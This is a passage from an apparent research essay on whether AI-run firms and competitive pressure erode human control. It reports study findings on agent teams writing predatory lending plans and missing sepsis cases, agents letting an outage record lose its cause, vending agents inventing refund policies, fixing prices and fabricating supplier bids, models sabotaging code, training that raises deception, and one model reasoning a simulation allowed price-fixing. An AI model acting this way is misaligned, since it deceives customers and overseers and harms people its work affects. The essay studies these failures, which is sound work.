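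The column describes a hypothetical law firm whose model learns from every opinion the firm writes and every correction a partner makes to an associate's draft, until it has the combined judgment of the firm's best lawyers. At such a firm, the first premise would be false and the second half true. The model would learn what the firm now keeps in prompts and stored notes, but partners would still decide which work to give it, who must sign an opinion and how many associates to hire.

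Competitive pressure, the third premise, would remain and might grow, because a firm that adopted such a model two years late would be competing with models that had two more years of experience. The fourth premise, that the process continues whichever model firms use, would weaken. In Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem's customer service experiment, one model could use the rules that another had written. Experience stored in one model's weights is harder to copy into a rival supplier's model, so firms would find it harder to switch, and individual suppliers would matter more.

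The fifth premise, that firms and markets are the best place to intervene, would be weakened most. Whoever controlled the updates could decide what every copy of the model learned, which would make the developer a much more attractive target for regulation. Tests before release would also cover only the model's behavior at release, before it had learned on the job. But rules about who may approve a refund, or when a person has to review a case, would work just as well for a model that learns.

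### When AI agents write the procedures

It is harder to say whether the firm or the model is adapting when a frozen model does the adapting on the firm's behalf. In the experiments with self-written scaffolds, the model did much of the work an engineer would otherwise have done, even though its weights never changed. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) reports that scaffolds built by AI raised the average accuracy of a small model, GPT-5.4-mini, by 27.5 percentage points from 48.8%. With the best of these scaffolds, it scored higher than the larger GPT-5.4 did without one. People still designed better scaffolds for problems that were hard to reduce to fixed steps.

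Some agents adapt during a task. Live-SWE-Agent, described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, changes its own tools while it is solving a software problem. Others also change how they improve. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) put the part that does the task and the part that makes improvements into one program, and let the agent edit both. In the original Darwin Gödel Machine, by contrast, people had written the instructions for analysing failures and choosing the next change.

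Zhang and colleagues tried this on predicting which research papers a conference would accept and on designing rewards for training simulated robots. Scores on new tasks rose from 0 to 0.71 for the papers and from 0.06 to 0.37 for the robots. The starting score of 0 is misleading because the first agent failed only to format its answers as required. Agents that could not edit their improvement procedure are a better comparison, and they reached 0 and 0.21. A version that people had customized for each task reached 0.59 and 0.35, so the agents did about as well as human engineers at this customization. Zhang and colleagues add that their results do not show that improvement keeps accelerating.

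So better models probably make firms adapt faster. Lee and colleagues think their method became practical only after coding agents improved around early 2026. If so, a new release both handles a firm's refunds more accurately and designs better procedures for handling them. A study that credited the model only with the accuracy, and the firm with the new procedures, would underestimate the model's effect.

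Proposing a change is different from deciding whether to keep it. Wang's framework records who may change what, so a manager allowed to change how a team assigns work might have no right to change how the company audits that work. Suppose an AI agent at the retailer drafts 50 changes to the refund procedure each week, tests them on past claims and adopts those that lower the cost per claim. The model proposes every change, but someone at the firm chose cost per claim as the measure, allowed the agent to adopt changes without asking, and could withdraw that permission. In that sense the firm still does the adapting, and its managers can still be held responsible for the results.

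The measure then matters a great deal. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper warns that if a test leaves out properties such as safety, repeated self-modification could amplify misalignment from one generation to the next. Zhang and colleagues found no harmful behaviour in their own runs, which were confined to isolated computers. The retailer's agent would have a similar weakness if its measure did not count customers with genuine claims who gave up after a third request for a photograph.

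People may not keep control of these choices for long, since a manager who has to approve 50 changes a week will probably start approving them without checking. In the main *Hyperagents* experiments, people still set the tests and the rule for choosing which agents to build on, but in preliminary experiments Zhang and colleagues have already let the agents improve that rule too.

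## Whether well-behaved AI systems can make up a harmful firm

Suppose the retailer replaces its refund department with nine AI agents, all running a model that treats customers fairly when it handles a whole claim alone. The department could still treat customers unfairly. Christiano's question about when an aligned firm would turn against the people it serves started a debate that relied on stories and invented numbers. Researchers have since built small simulated firms out of AI agents and compared them with a single agent doing the same work.

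### One agent against a team

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, built a consultancy and a software team from AI agents. The consultancy's agents had roles such as research director and cost analyst, and emailed one another while a communications director wrote a proposal for the client. In the software team, a project manager split up the work, and coders wrote the pieces and approved one another's code.

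The ten consulting tasks came from cases where US federal agencies had taken action against companies. In one, a bank wants 25% more profit from its loans and mentions that its best customers are often poorer households and minority communities who keep refinancing and paying late fees. The two software tasks were to recommend news articles when false stories attract the most views, and to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis when treatment costs eight times as much as discharge.

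An AI model graded each proposal for business value and ethics. The business rubric came from consulting competitions, and the eight ethics criteria were adapted from the public document describing how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. The software tasks were scored without a judge, using article views and cost per patient for business value, and false articles and missed sepsis cases for ethics. All scores ran from 0 to 1.

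On the bank task, a single agent running Claude Opus 4.1 refused to target poorer customers and suggested financial health programmes instead. Shen and colleagues report that it scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics. A team of agents running the same model scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics. It proposed finding customers through low-income postcodes, selling them loans with 18-month refinancing cycles, and keeping records that would help the bank defend itself to regulators.

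The table shows the team's average score minus the single agent's, for Opus 4.1 and the newer Opus 4.5.

| Task | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting | +0.55 | −0.48 | +0.06 | −0.05 |
| News articles | +0.09 | −0.14 | +0.10 | −0.14 |
| Sepsis | +0.16 | −0.15 | +0.01 | −0.01 |

Single agents refused more often than teams, and refusals were scored as perfectly ethical, but this explains only about a fifth of the gap in ethics scores on the consulting tasks for Opus 4.1. Human raters who judged 74 proposals blind also found the teams' proposals less ethical, giving them an average score of 0.38, compared with 0.72 for the single agents' proposals.

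With Opus 4.5, the gap between single agents and teams nearly disappeared on the consulting and sepsis tasks, which fits the view that better alignment would solve the problem. On the news task, single agents and teams became more careful by the same amount, so the gap did not change. A few Opus 4.5 teams still produced very unethical proposals on two of the consulting tasks.

The OpenAI models mostly showed no ethics gap between single agents and teams, but for less encouraging reasons. Single agents running GPT-4.1 scored about as low on ethics as the teams did, and GPT-5-mini agents often failed to format their emails correctly. A gap can appear only if the model behaves well alone and the team is competent enough to get something done.

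Shen and colleagues generated 90 consultancies with different sizes, hierarchies and lines of communication. These differences had little effect on the scores, while the share of agents instructed to ignore ethics had a much larger effect.

### Diffusion of responsibility

The transcripts suggest how a team of careful agents becomes careless. Agents with narrow consulting jobs, such as making financial projections, did their part without considering ethics. When other agents objected by email, their colleagues ignored them and then stopped writing to them. In one run of the news task, a coder devised a strategy that maximized misinformation and asked a second coder to approve it. The second coder approved it, despite having written a more balanced algorithm itself.

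People show a similar pattern, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. Someone who would help in an emergency if they were alone may do nothing in a crowd, because anyone could help. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether this explains the gap. They used the sepsis and news tasks again, with five Claude models and teams of one project manager and eight coders.

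In the sepsis task, the agents had to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient, which was impossible. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so a program had to treat at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Even if it discharged the other 73 at $500 each, the average would be $1,445. The agents therefore had to choose which goal to give up.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for a single agent, a difference of about 16 or 17 of the 28 patients. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On the news task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. So the improvement from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 wasn't the start of a steady trend, and a small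 gap on one task didn't reliably mean a small gap on another.

Srinivasan and colleagues then had an AI model read the sepsis transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Teams running Mythos Preview did each of these less often than single agents. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average. Adjusting for these three behaviours reduced the difference to 4 points, so the behaviours account for about 84% of it.

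This alone doesn't prove that diffusion of responsibility causes the gap, because teams that test their programs may also be more careful in other ways. On the news task, the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7. Better evidence comes from experiments in which Srinivasan and colleagues changed who was responsible.

### What made the teams safer

The most obvious remedies were unreliable. Agents reviewed one another's work, and in some versions the reviewers were told to look for safety problems in the whole system. In another version, every coder was told it was personally responsible for the safety of the finished program. A group chat helped the two most capable models somewhat on the sepsis task, but not dependably.

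Making one coder responsible for the whole program's safety and letting it change anybody's code worked better, raising the sepsis score by 26 points over an ordinary team. When the project manager also wrote a document stating the safety requirements before dividing up the work, the gain was 32 points. The document seems to have worked differently from the safety lead. It made the agents' separate decisions more cautious, but it didn't make them test more or find more harm.

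The combination was also the most reliable remedy on the news task, although teams running Opus 4.6 still scored 8 points below a single agent. In a version of the consulting tasks with Opus 4.1, an independent ethics lead raised the ethics score of the teams' proposals above the single agent's.

These remedies changed the organization without changing the agents' weights, so they support the view that firms are a good place to intervene. But an alignment researcher could fairly object that the agents weren't well behaved to begin with. An agent that would fix a dangerous program when working alone but ignores the same danger in a team has a fault that better training might remove.

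Training away an AI agent's tendency to stay within its assigned task could be difficult because we usually want agents to behave that way. An agent that rewrites other people's work whenever it sees a problem can also do damage. The safety lead avoids this conflict because its assigned task is to fix the whole program.

### A record without the cause

Harm can also build up in a firm's records. In *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations*, published on Strange Loop Canon, Rohit Krishnan describes a simulated service company, Helios Field Services, where five AI agents run operations, finance, customer relations, engineering and compliance. A medical customer suffers an outage, partly because of a decision to hold an approval, and the agents must respond as evidence arrives.

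The finance agent wrote that the problem was "release timing" and left out the decision to hold the approval. The engineering agent read this and described only a sequence of software releases. The operations agent then added a note about a handoff to the work order. By the sixth round, the company's account of the outage no longer included its cause. The billing system also showed a stopped clock, although the outage had lasted long enough to entitle the customer to a credit and a review.

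All five agents received decisive evidence in the fifth round but wrote five more reports without correcting the story. Pressure from the company's leadership made no apparent difference. A single agent that went through the same events kept the record accurate.

Krishnan had to search for a setting that would produce this result. In the failed attempts, the agents stayed cautious when the scenario amounted to asking them to lie about a cause, reported the problem at its true severity when serious evidence was easy to see, and kept the clock accurate when its correct use was obvious. Prompts that told them to read carefully and revise outdated explanations prevented the drift, as did goals that mentioned integrity. When every agent could see the same document, the company behaved like a group editing a single note.

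The experiment shows that truthful agents can produce a false record, but not how often they would. Several of the failed attempts also suggest simple precautions, such as keeping one shared account of an incident. In real companies, though, finance and engineering often have separate systems and good reasons to restrict access to them.

### Agents that serve different people

Rival firms don't share an owner or a goal, so their position is closer to the one studied in *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026). There, each agent served a different user, and the users' requests competed for a limited resource: a computing budget, a clinic's appointments, a group order or booking, or the last places in a software release. In a comparison condition, a single coordinator served all the users.

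Teams did worse than the coordinator in all four settings. With the computing budget, teams running Claude Opus 5 achieved 30% of the best possible result and the coordinator achieved 64%. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 12% and 32%. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without asking between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did.

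Letting agents message one another didn't always help. At the clinic, Opus 5 agents that could do so got 69.5% of urgent patients seen in time while also rebooking the patients they displaced, compared with 81.0% for agents that could use only shared notes and the calendar. In the group orders and bookings, agents often committed to a choice before reading a message another agent had already sent.

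Some of the failures were easy to fix. At the clinic, Paliskara and colleagues told agents to insist on a same-day appointment, act on information from other callers and book before ending the call. The Opus 5 team's success rate rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. For the computing budget, groups of four and eight beat the coordinator after gaining a team lead instructed to rank jobs by value.

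Duvenaud thought the outcome of AI competition might depend on whether collective action becomes easier as everyone gets smarter. Opus 5 teams did better than Sonnet 5 teams with the computing budget, which is weak evidence that it does. But the users in this experiment would mostly have gained from a sensible compromise, and their agents failed to find one. Critch's boards understand the compromise and still have a reason to break it. A team lead could solve this for rival companies only if something like a regulator took on the role.

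### Agents told to make money

In the experiments so far, a model behaved better alone than in a team, but other tests show that a single agent can also misbehave when its job is to make a profit. Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* reports on work by Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School, who had 20 commercial AI models each run a simulated vending machine business for a year. The agents started with $500 and had to maximize profit, with no instructions to break rules or to follow them.

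Agents in the simulation refused refunds by claiming that defects were normal variation, and invented company policies to avoid accepting returns. When four of them shared a market, three formed a price-fixing cartel, which collapsed after one member caught another undercutting the agreed price. Agents were charged for the tokens they used, so thinking cost money, and some responded by dismissing most refund requests without reading them properly.

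The cartel is the kind of example Christiano had asked Critch for, because the firms' AI systems cooperated on a simple commercial goal at other people's expense. But the owners would have profited rather than lost control, as with Critch's two monopolies.

Later models give mixed evidence on whether better training removes this behaviour. Andon Labs, which runs the simulation, found no deception or power-seeking by Claude Opus 4.8, although the model still sometimes fixed prices (*Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, 2026). In June, its *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) called Claude Fable 5 a step back towards the earlier models. By August, Claude Opus 5 had set a record average balance of $11,182 while fabricating supplier bids, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026).

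Opus 4.8 also earned much less than its predecessors. A company choosing a model by profit would pass it over, so competition could favour less honest models. However, much of the difference came from bad trading. Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 did, accepted worse prices from suppliers and often left its machine mostly empty. An honest model could avoid these mistakes, so the results don't show that honesty itself reduced profits.

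We can't assume that individual agents behave well outside the vending business either. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes leading models that sabotaged code and assisted fraud in tests. If the agents in a harmful firm would also cause harm alone, the firm is not evidence that well-behaved agents can make up a harmful firm.

### Market feedback in the weights

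The weights of all these agents were fixed, whereas *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) studies agents whose weights the market changes. The title alludes to an essay that uses the god Moloch as a symbol of competition that leaves everyone worse off.

El and Zou used two small open models, Qwen and Llama, each with 8 billion parameters. For the sales task, a model wrote two pitches for a real product, and 20 simulated customers each commented on both and chose one. El and Zou then trained the model to write more like the winning pitch. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments. They did the same with election messages and simulated voters, and with social media posts and simulated users. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful throughout.

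After the second kind of training, Llama's sales pitches beat those of the original model 55.9% of the time, and the share that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%. The largest change was in Qwen's social media posts. They won 57.5% of comparisons, and the share containing disinformation nearly tripled, from 1.66% to 4.79%. Harmful content increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm. The exception was disinformation in Llama's social media posts, which fell from 7.78% to 5.53%.

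The customers were simulated, but real people also preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches, in 520 of 925 comparisons. It is less clear that deception made the pitches more successful. With the simpler kind of training, Qwen's pitches won only 50.08% of the time, yet misrepresentation rose from 0.91% to 1.43%. Some of this increase may therefore come from training the model on its own writing, regardless of which pitches win. Training another copy on randomly chosen pitches would help separate this effect from the effect of selecting winners.

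If market feedback does make models more deceptive, the risk doesn't lie clearly in either the firm or the AI system. Christiano could argue that a model that misleads people against its instructions is an ordinary alignment failure. Critch could argue that customers' choices would push any seller's model toward deception. A firm that trained an open model on its own sales would also be doing part of the developer's job.

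### How far the simulations resemble real firms

Srinivasan and colleagues deliberately set goals that no program could meet at the same time, and Shen and colleagues chose tasks in which profit conflicts with ethics. This is a sensible way to find out which goal the agents will give up, but it doesn't show how often ordinary work forces such a choice. Enforcement cases show that real companies face these conflicts, though such cases are a selection of the worst. The agents may also behave differently when they suspect a test. Opus 4.8 often knew that it was in a simulation, and in one run it reasoned that the simulation allowed price-fixing.

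None of the simulated consultancies or software teams could lose customers to a rival or go out of business. The experiments therefore test whether AI systems still behave well when work is divided among them, but provide little evidence about the effects of competition. Competition could make outcomes better or worse. A bank that exploited its borrowers might lose them to a rival, or it might drive a more scrupulous bank out of business.

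The simulated firms also had no human staff. An employee who noticed that an outage record was false could refuse to sign it or call a journalist. But human managers may ask for worse behaviour when an AI system will carry it out. *Whistleblowers can contain the unethical externalities of human-AI delegation*, by Purcell, Köbis and colleagues, cites experiments suggesting that people request profitable misconduct from AI agents more often than from other people, and that AI agents are more likely to comply.

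The harms in these experiments, such as missed sepsis cases and unfair loans, also differ from a lasting loss of human influence. A closer test of the dispute would put mixed teams of people and AI agents in firms that can fail, and vary the model and the strength of competition. If better-aligned models kept the firms behaving well even when rivals threatened to bankrupt them, the result would support Christiano's side. If the same models behaved well in a firm protected from competition, but the people in charge loosened their control as competition increased, it would support Critch's.

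## How strongly competition pushes firms to remove people

Real firms, unlike the simulated ones, can lose their customers and go bankrupt. The firm-centred argument depends on this threat being strong enough that companies which keep people in charge either shrink or abandon the practice. Competition could cause this through selection, in which firms with better methods take sales from firms with worse ones, or through imitation, in which the worse firms survive by copying their rivals. Selection can happen without any manager wanting the result, but it is usually slow.

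### How long selection takes

Suppose retailers that have automated their refunds have 10% of the market, and their sales grow 5% a year faster than other retailers' sales. They would take about 90 years to reach 90% of the market. The ratio of their sales to other retailers' sales would have to grow 81-fold, from 1/9 to 9, and it grows by a factor of 1.05 each year (ln 81 / ln 1.05 ≈ 90). If their sales grew 50% a year faster, it would take about 11 years.

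| How much faster sales grow each year | Years from 1% to 10% of the market | Years from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 121 | 222 |
| 5% | 49 | 90 |
| 20% | 13 | 24 |
| 50% | 6 | 11 |

Automating refunds alone would probably not let a retailer grow even 5% a year faster than its rivals. If handling refunds makes up 2% of its costs and AI halves that expense, it can cut prices by about 1%. Even if customers care so much about price that this brings in 5% more sales, the retailer gains that 5% only once. To keep growing faster than its rivals, it would have to find new savings each year before they caught up, perhaps by automating one department after another, as the companies in Critch's production web do.

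Imitation can be much faster. Suppose that each year, one in five of the retailers that still use people for refunds switches to AI. The share of retailers using people then falls from 90% to just under 10% in ten years (0.9 × 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.097), even if none of them loses a customer. So if firms remove people quickly, it will probably be because managers chose to. Those managers may be responding to gains they believe their rivals are making, and they could be wrong about those gains.

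### Why worse firms survive

Inefficient firms are common, according to Syverson's *What Determines Productivity* (2010). They would be rare if competition eliminated them quickly. Syverson compared factories within narrow US manufacturing industries by how much they produced from the same labour, equipment and materials. On average, the factory at the 90th percentile produced 1.92 times as much as the one at the 10th. Other economists found that this ratio was above 5 in China and India. In the computer industry, which is newer, a firm at the 75th percentile is 400% more productive than one at the 25th, according to Conversable Economist's *The Dispersion of High- and Low-Productivity Firms Within an Industry* (2019).

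On average, a factory that is ahead of its industry keeps 60% to 80% of its lead a year later. At 70% a year, about a sixth of the lead would remain after five years. This is a problem for the arithmetic above, which assumes that the same firms stay ahead for decades. Syverson also reports that more productive firms are more likely to survive in almost every country, period and industry that economists have studied. But this selection has not been strong enough to close the gaps between firms.

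These figures come from factories before today's AI, and they partly measure market power. Most of the data record a factory's revenue rather than the number of goods it makes, so a factory that can charge high prices looks productive.

In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, the essayist Gwern Branwen offers an explanation for the slow pace. Evolution needs variation, selection and replication, and firms have only the first two. A bacterium copies itself almost perfectly, but a successful company's new division may have none of what made the parent successful, because companies are made of people. Gwern argues that if firms could replicate, the descendants of one superb company would have taken over every industry by now.

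Firms also get very little information from failure. A company makes millions of decisions and then either survives or goes bankrupt. If it goes bankrupt, nobody can say for certain whether the cause was a bad accountant, a bad location or bad luck, so its rivals can't be sure what to avoid.

Gwern's argument seems too strong for some industries. Fast-food chains, for example, have copied themselves into thousands of branches by writing down procedures that new employees can follow. But the argument does weaken the comparison between competition and natural selection, because that comparison depends on firms inheriting good methods by copying one another.

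### Firms that software could copy

Gwern contrasts companies with software such as the game-playing program AlphaZero, which engineers can copy exactly and then improve in small steps. An automated retailer would be more like AlphaZero than like today's companies. If its methods consisted of prompts, notes and code, its owner could open a second retailer that handled refunds the same way. Complete logs would also make it easier to learn from failures. For example, the coding agent in Lee and colleagues' experiments could draw on the full logs of earlier scaffolds when designing better ones.

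Copying also raises the relative cost of keeping people. Suppose one retailer's system sends unclear claims to an experienced clerk and another's settles every claim by itself. Both owners can copy their software overnight, but the first also has to find and train another clerk for every copy. The more of a firm its owner can copy, the more the people in it limit how fast it grows. This seems to be the best reason to expect competition to become a much stronger force than it was in Syverson's data.

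But copying is just as useful to rivals. If a good refund method leaks, or reaches every firm through a shared supplier, firms would differ little in how they handle refunds, so selection would have little effect. Automation would then spread by imitation. Warehouses, licences and a good reputation would also remain hard to copy.

Most firms are still far from replacing people with AI. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, surveyed nearly 70,000 adults in 62 countries and found that fewer than 10% use generative AI for work every day, according to Nairametrics' *AI use at work remains below 10% despite global adoption surge* (2026). Many businesses that have adopted AI use off-the-shelf tools for isolated tasks. The adoption gap between large and small firms grew from 23 percentage points in 2023 to 35 in 2025. Small firms seem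 slow to imitate large ones, although a gap between early and late adopters often widens before it closes.

Firms also don't usually describe removing people as a goal. In surveys reported in *AI impact on employment 2026* (De Lima, Johnston and Malin, 2026), 64% of firms named more efficient processes as an objective of their AI spending, and 24% named a smaller workforce. Only 22% of AI projects were meant to end up fully autonomous. But a firm can end up with fewer people without aiming to, and the share of firms reporting that AI had reduced their workforce was 5 percentage points higher than the share reporting that it had increased it.

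### What has happened to jobs

Two labour market research groups, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that most of this gap comes from workers who were never hired, rather than from layoffs. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

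A firm can shrink a lot without dismissing anyone, and layoff counts would show none of that reduction. If 15% of a call centre's staff leave each year and the firm replaces none of them, it has 44% of its original staff after five years.

The size of the shortfall depends on the method. *Three Million Missing Jobs*, by the Burning Glass Institute's own chief economist, Levanon, estimates about twice as many missing jobs by extending the faster growth of 2015 to 2019. The timing suggests that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom also explain part of the shortfall. According to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026), employment in the main white-collar sectors peaked in November 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT on the last day of that month, so AI can't have started the decline, though it may have prolonged it. The same sectors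 have kept increasing their output with fewer workers, which we would expect if AI were replacing people, but also if firms were correcting for having hired too many.

Customer service is closer to the refund desk and shows a larger effect. Goldman Sachs found that employment in US call centres is 39% below its trend, according to Infobae's *Goldman Sachs contó 208.000 despidos en Estados Unidos que las empresas atribuyeron* (2026). The workforce data company Revelio Labs puts worldwide call centre employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The US figure is larger partly because it is measured against a rising trend rather than a past peak, but Revelio Labs also found that the decline began in rich countries, where replacing a worker saves the most.

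Goldman Sachs' estimate of US jobs lost to AI is small relative to total employment. IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Warns AI Is Cutting Jobs Beyond Silicon Valley* (2026) reports the estimate that AI lowers payroll growth by about 25,000 jobs a month by replacing people and raises it by about 9,000 by making workers more useful. The net reduction of 16,000 a month comes to about 190,000 a year, compared with nearly 160 million payroll jobs nationwide.

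Employers' own explanations are less reliable. US companies have blamed AI for 208,000 layoffs since May 2023, by Goldman Sachs' count. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which keeps a separate count, recorded 38,579 such cuts in May 2026, 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November, according to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs Against 319,000 Data Centre Construction* (2026). AI's ability to replace people is unlikely to have risen and fallen like that. The monthly figures probably reflect a few large announcements and whatever reason executives find convenient at the time.

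The clearest evidence against strong pressure is an OECD survey of more than 8,000 employers in 13 countries, published on 1 December. Infobae reports that 11% of firms using AI had reduced their staff in the past year, compared with 12% of firms not using it, and that 39% of the AI users had grown. Only 9% of the AI users that shrank said AI played a major role, or about one in a hundred of all firms using AI. Kurir's *Mladi bez iskustva prvi na udaru* reports that 71% of firms using AI expect it to have no effect on their headcount over the next year.

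Managers who look further ahead are more pessimistic about jobs. When the Conference Board, a business research group, asked 775 leaders about the next two years, 47% expected AI to reduce full-time employment and 5% expected it to have the opposite effect (Business News This Week, *Just 11% of Companies Have Fully Integrated AI Implications into Workforce Planning*, 2026). In the same survey, 37% planned to invest in AI instead of adding staff, and 17% listed cutting full-time jobs among their main plans.

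Weak demand could turn such plans into job cuts. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Labor Disruption* (2026), Goldman Sachs expects AI to displace about 9% of US workers over a decade but warns that firms might automate faster in a recession to save on wages. Today's figures may therefore understate how quickly firms would automate when competition threatens their survival.

### The study of 22,000 companies

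People who doubt that AI destroys jobs often cite a study of 22,000 companies. Heritage Foundation economists E.J. Antoni and Peter St. Onge use it in a Townhall opinion article (2026) to argue that the heaviest users of AI increased white-collar employment by 10.2% and entry-level employment by 12%.

The figures match those in *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026), a study of 21,559 US firms, though the study's 10.2% covers all employees rather than white-collar ones. Its data on AI spending came from the payment records of Ramp, a company that handles business cards and bills, and its headcounts came from Revelio Labs, which builds them from online professional profiles. A firm counted as an adopter once it had spent at least $100 a month on AI for three consecutive months. The heavy users were the third of adopters with the highest AI spending per employee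 at the start, which averaged $33.67 a month.

Kharazian and colleagues compared the third of adopters that spent the most on AI with firms that later spent as heavily but had not yet begun. Over the two years after adoption, the heavy users' headcount averaged 10.2% more than expected from this comparison. Even their customer service staff grew, by about 6%. The other two-thirds of adopters, which spent $2.78 per employee, showed no clear change.

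However, the heavy users are unusual firms. The 1,664 heavy users averaged 27 employees before they adopted AI, while the 3,969 lighter users averaged 193. By these figures, the heavy users employed only about 5% of the adopters' workers. They were also already growing fast, and their headcount had diverged from the comparison firms' in 3 of the 11 earlier months the researchers checked. A start-up that has just raised money may buy AI tools and hire people in the same month, without either causing the other.

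Even if AI did make these firms grow, that would be consistent with the firm-centred argument. If competition selects for better methods, firms that use them should expand, and some of their new sales may come from rivals that then employ fewer people. Suppose a retailer that uses AI grows from 100 employees to 110 while its competitors lose 30 between them. Comparing the firms would show that AI users hire more, even though the industry had lost 20 jobs.

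The study also gives a rough idea of how fast selection could be. Eighteen months after adoption, heavy users' headcount was about 32% ahead of the comparison, or about 20% a year. If their sales pulled ahead at the same rate and kept doing so, firms like these would go from 10% to 90% of a market in about 24 years. That probably wouldn't happen, because small start-ups rarely sustain such growth.

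The study's results for young workers seem to conflict with *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (2025), which used the payroll records of millions of US workers. According to Kharazian and colleagues' summary, that paper found that employment fell by about 16% among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* measured which occupations AI could affect, not which firms had bought it. Both results could be right if a few small firms are hiring young people while many larger ones have stopped.

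### People in the AI companies' own work

If competition pushes firms to remove people wherever AI can do the work, AI companies should be among the first to do it, because they have the best models and watch one another closely. Their engineers write far less code than they used to. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and that each engineer was contributing more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024.

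Engineers at Anthropic now spend more of their time directing and reviewing. But if they reviewed for the same number of hours as before, code that once got an hour of review would get 80 seconds. They may well have other models check most of it. The number of people still involved is therefore a poor measure of how much they still decide.

Research has been harder to hand over to AI than coding. Anthropic estimated in September that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so it may be quite inaccurate, but the same method gave less than 1% for February.

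Google DeepMind gave a more cautious account in October. AI also wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company saw no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, said that AI helping to build its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

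Both companies clearly still need people. That doesn't show that they can resist competitive pressure, because they may keep people only where the models aren't good enough yet. To learn whether they can, we need cases in which a company gave something up to keep human control.

### Two decisions to slow down

Antoni and St. Onge proposed such a test in September. They argued that the leading AI companies wanted regulation to hold back smaller competitors, and that if the companies really thought AI was dangerous, they would voluntarily stop their next release and give up the revenue.

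Days later, Reuters carried a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorized tasks. Anthropic and Google were selling rival models at the time, so shelving it is hard to explain if competition forces every decision. But OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers waited only a few weeks longer for an improvement. A deceptive product could also have lost OpenAI customers, in which case commercial interest and caution both favored shelving the model.

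On 30 November, Anthropic delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). No incident had prompted it. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. Smaller-scale research at Anthropic and work at other companies continue during the delay.

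This resembles the conscientious retailer that keeps its refund staff while nine others automate, in that one company acted against its short-term interest and the overall outcome hardly changed. Its decision still matters to the dispute because it suggests that the leading AI companies have some room to choose. Antoni and St. Onge say that three of them have nearly 90% of AI revenue. A shop with thin margins has much less room, and it would be deciding about its staff rather than a release date, so we can infer little from AI developers' restraint about what ordinary deployers would do.

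### Whether people would resist

Employees and voters may not accept what managers choose. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, people mostly lose their influence without much resistance. The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, considers this implausible. Jedlička argues that such scenarios include the feedback that worsens disempowerment but leave out the feedback that would slow it, such as strikes, protests and political movements.

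Jedlička's historical examples of resistance are the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots of the 1830s, in which farm labourers destroyed threshing machines. In 2023, Hollywood writers went on strike and demanded protection from AI. Jedlička thinks resistance could be stronger this time because many of the affected workers are skilled professionals, who may be better at organizing. It also doesn't matter much whether AI caused a layoff, as long as the public believes it did.

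He expects countries to diverge as well. The European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and China's government controls companies more tightly, so AI may replace people at very different speeds. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe a global and permanent loss of influence, which would require all these countries to reach the same outcome. Critch would presumably answer that slower countries lose ground to faster ones, as in the third version of his story. But the selection arithmetic suggests that this could take decades, and laws that slow the replacement of workers could give people more time.

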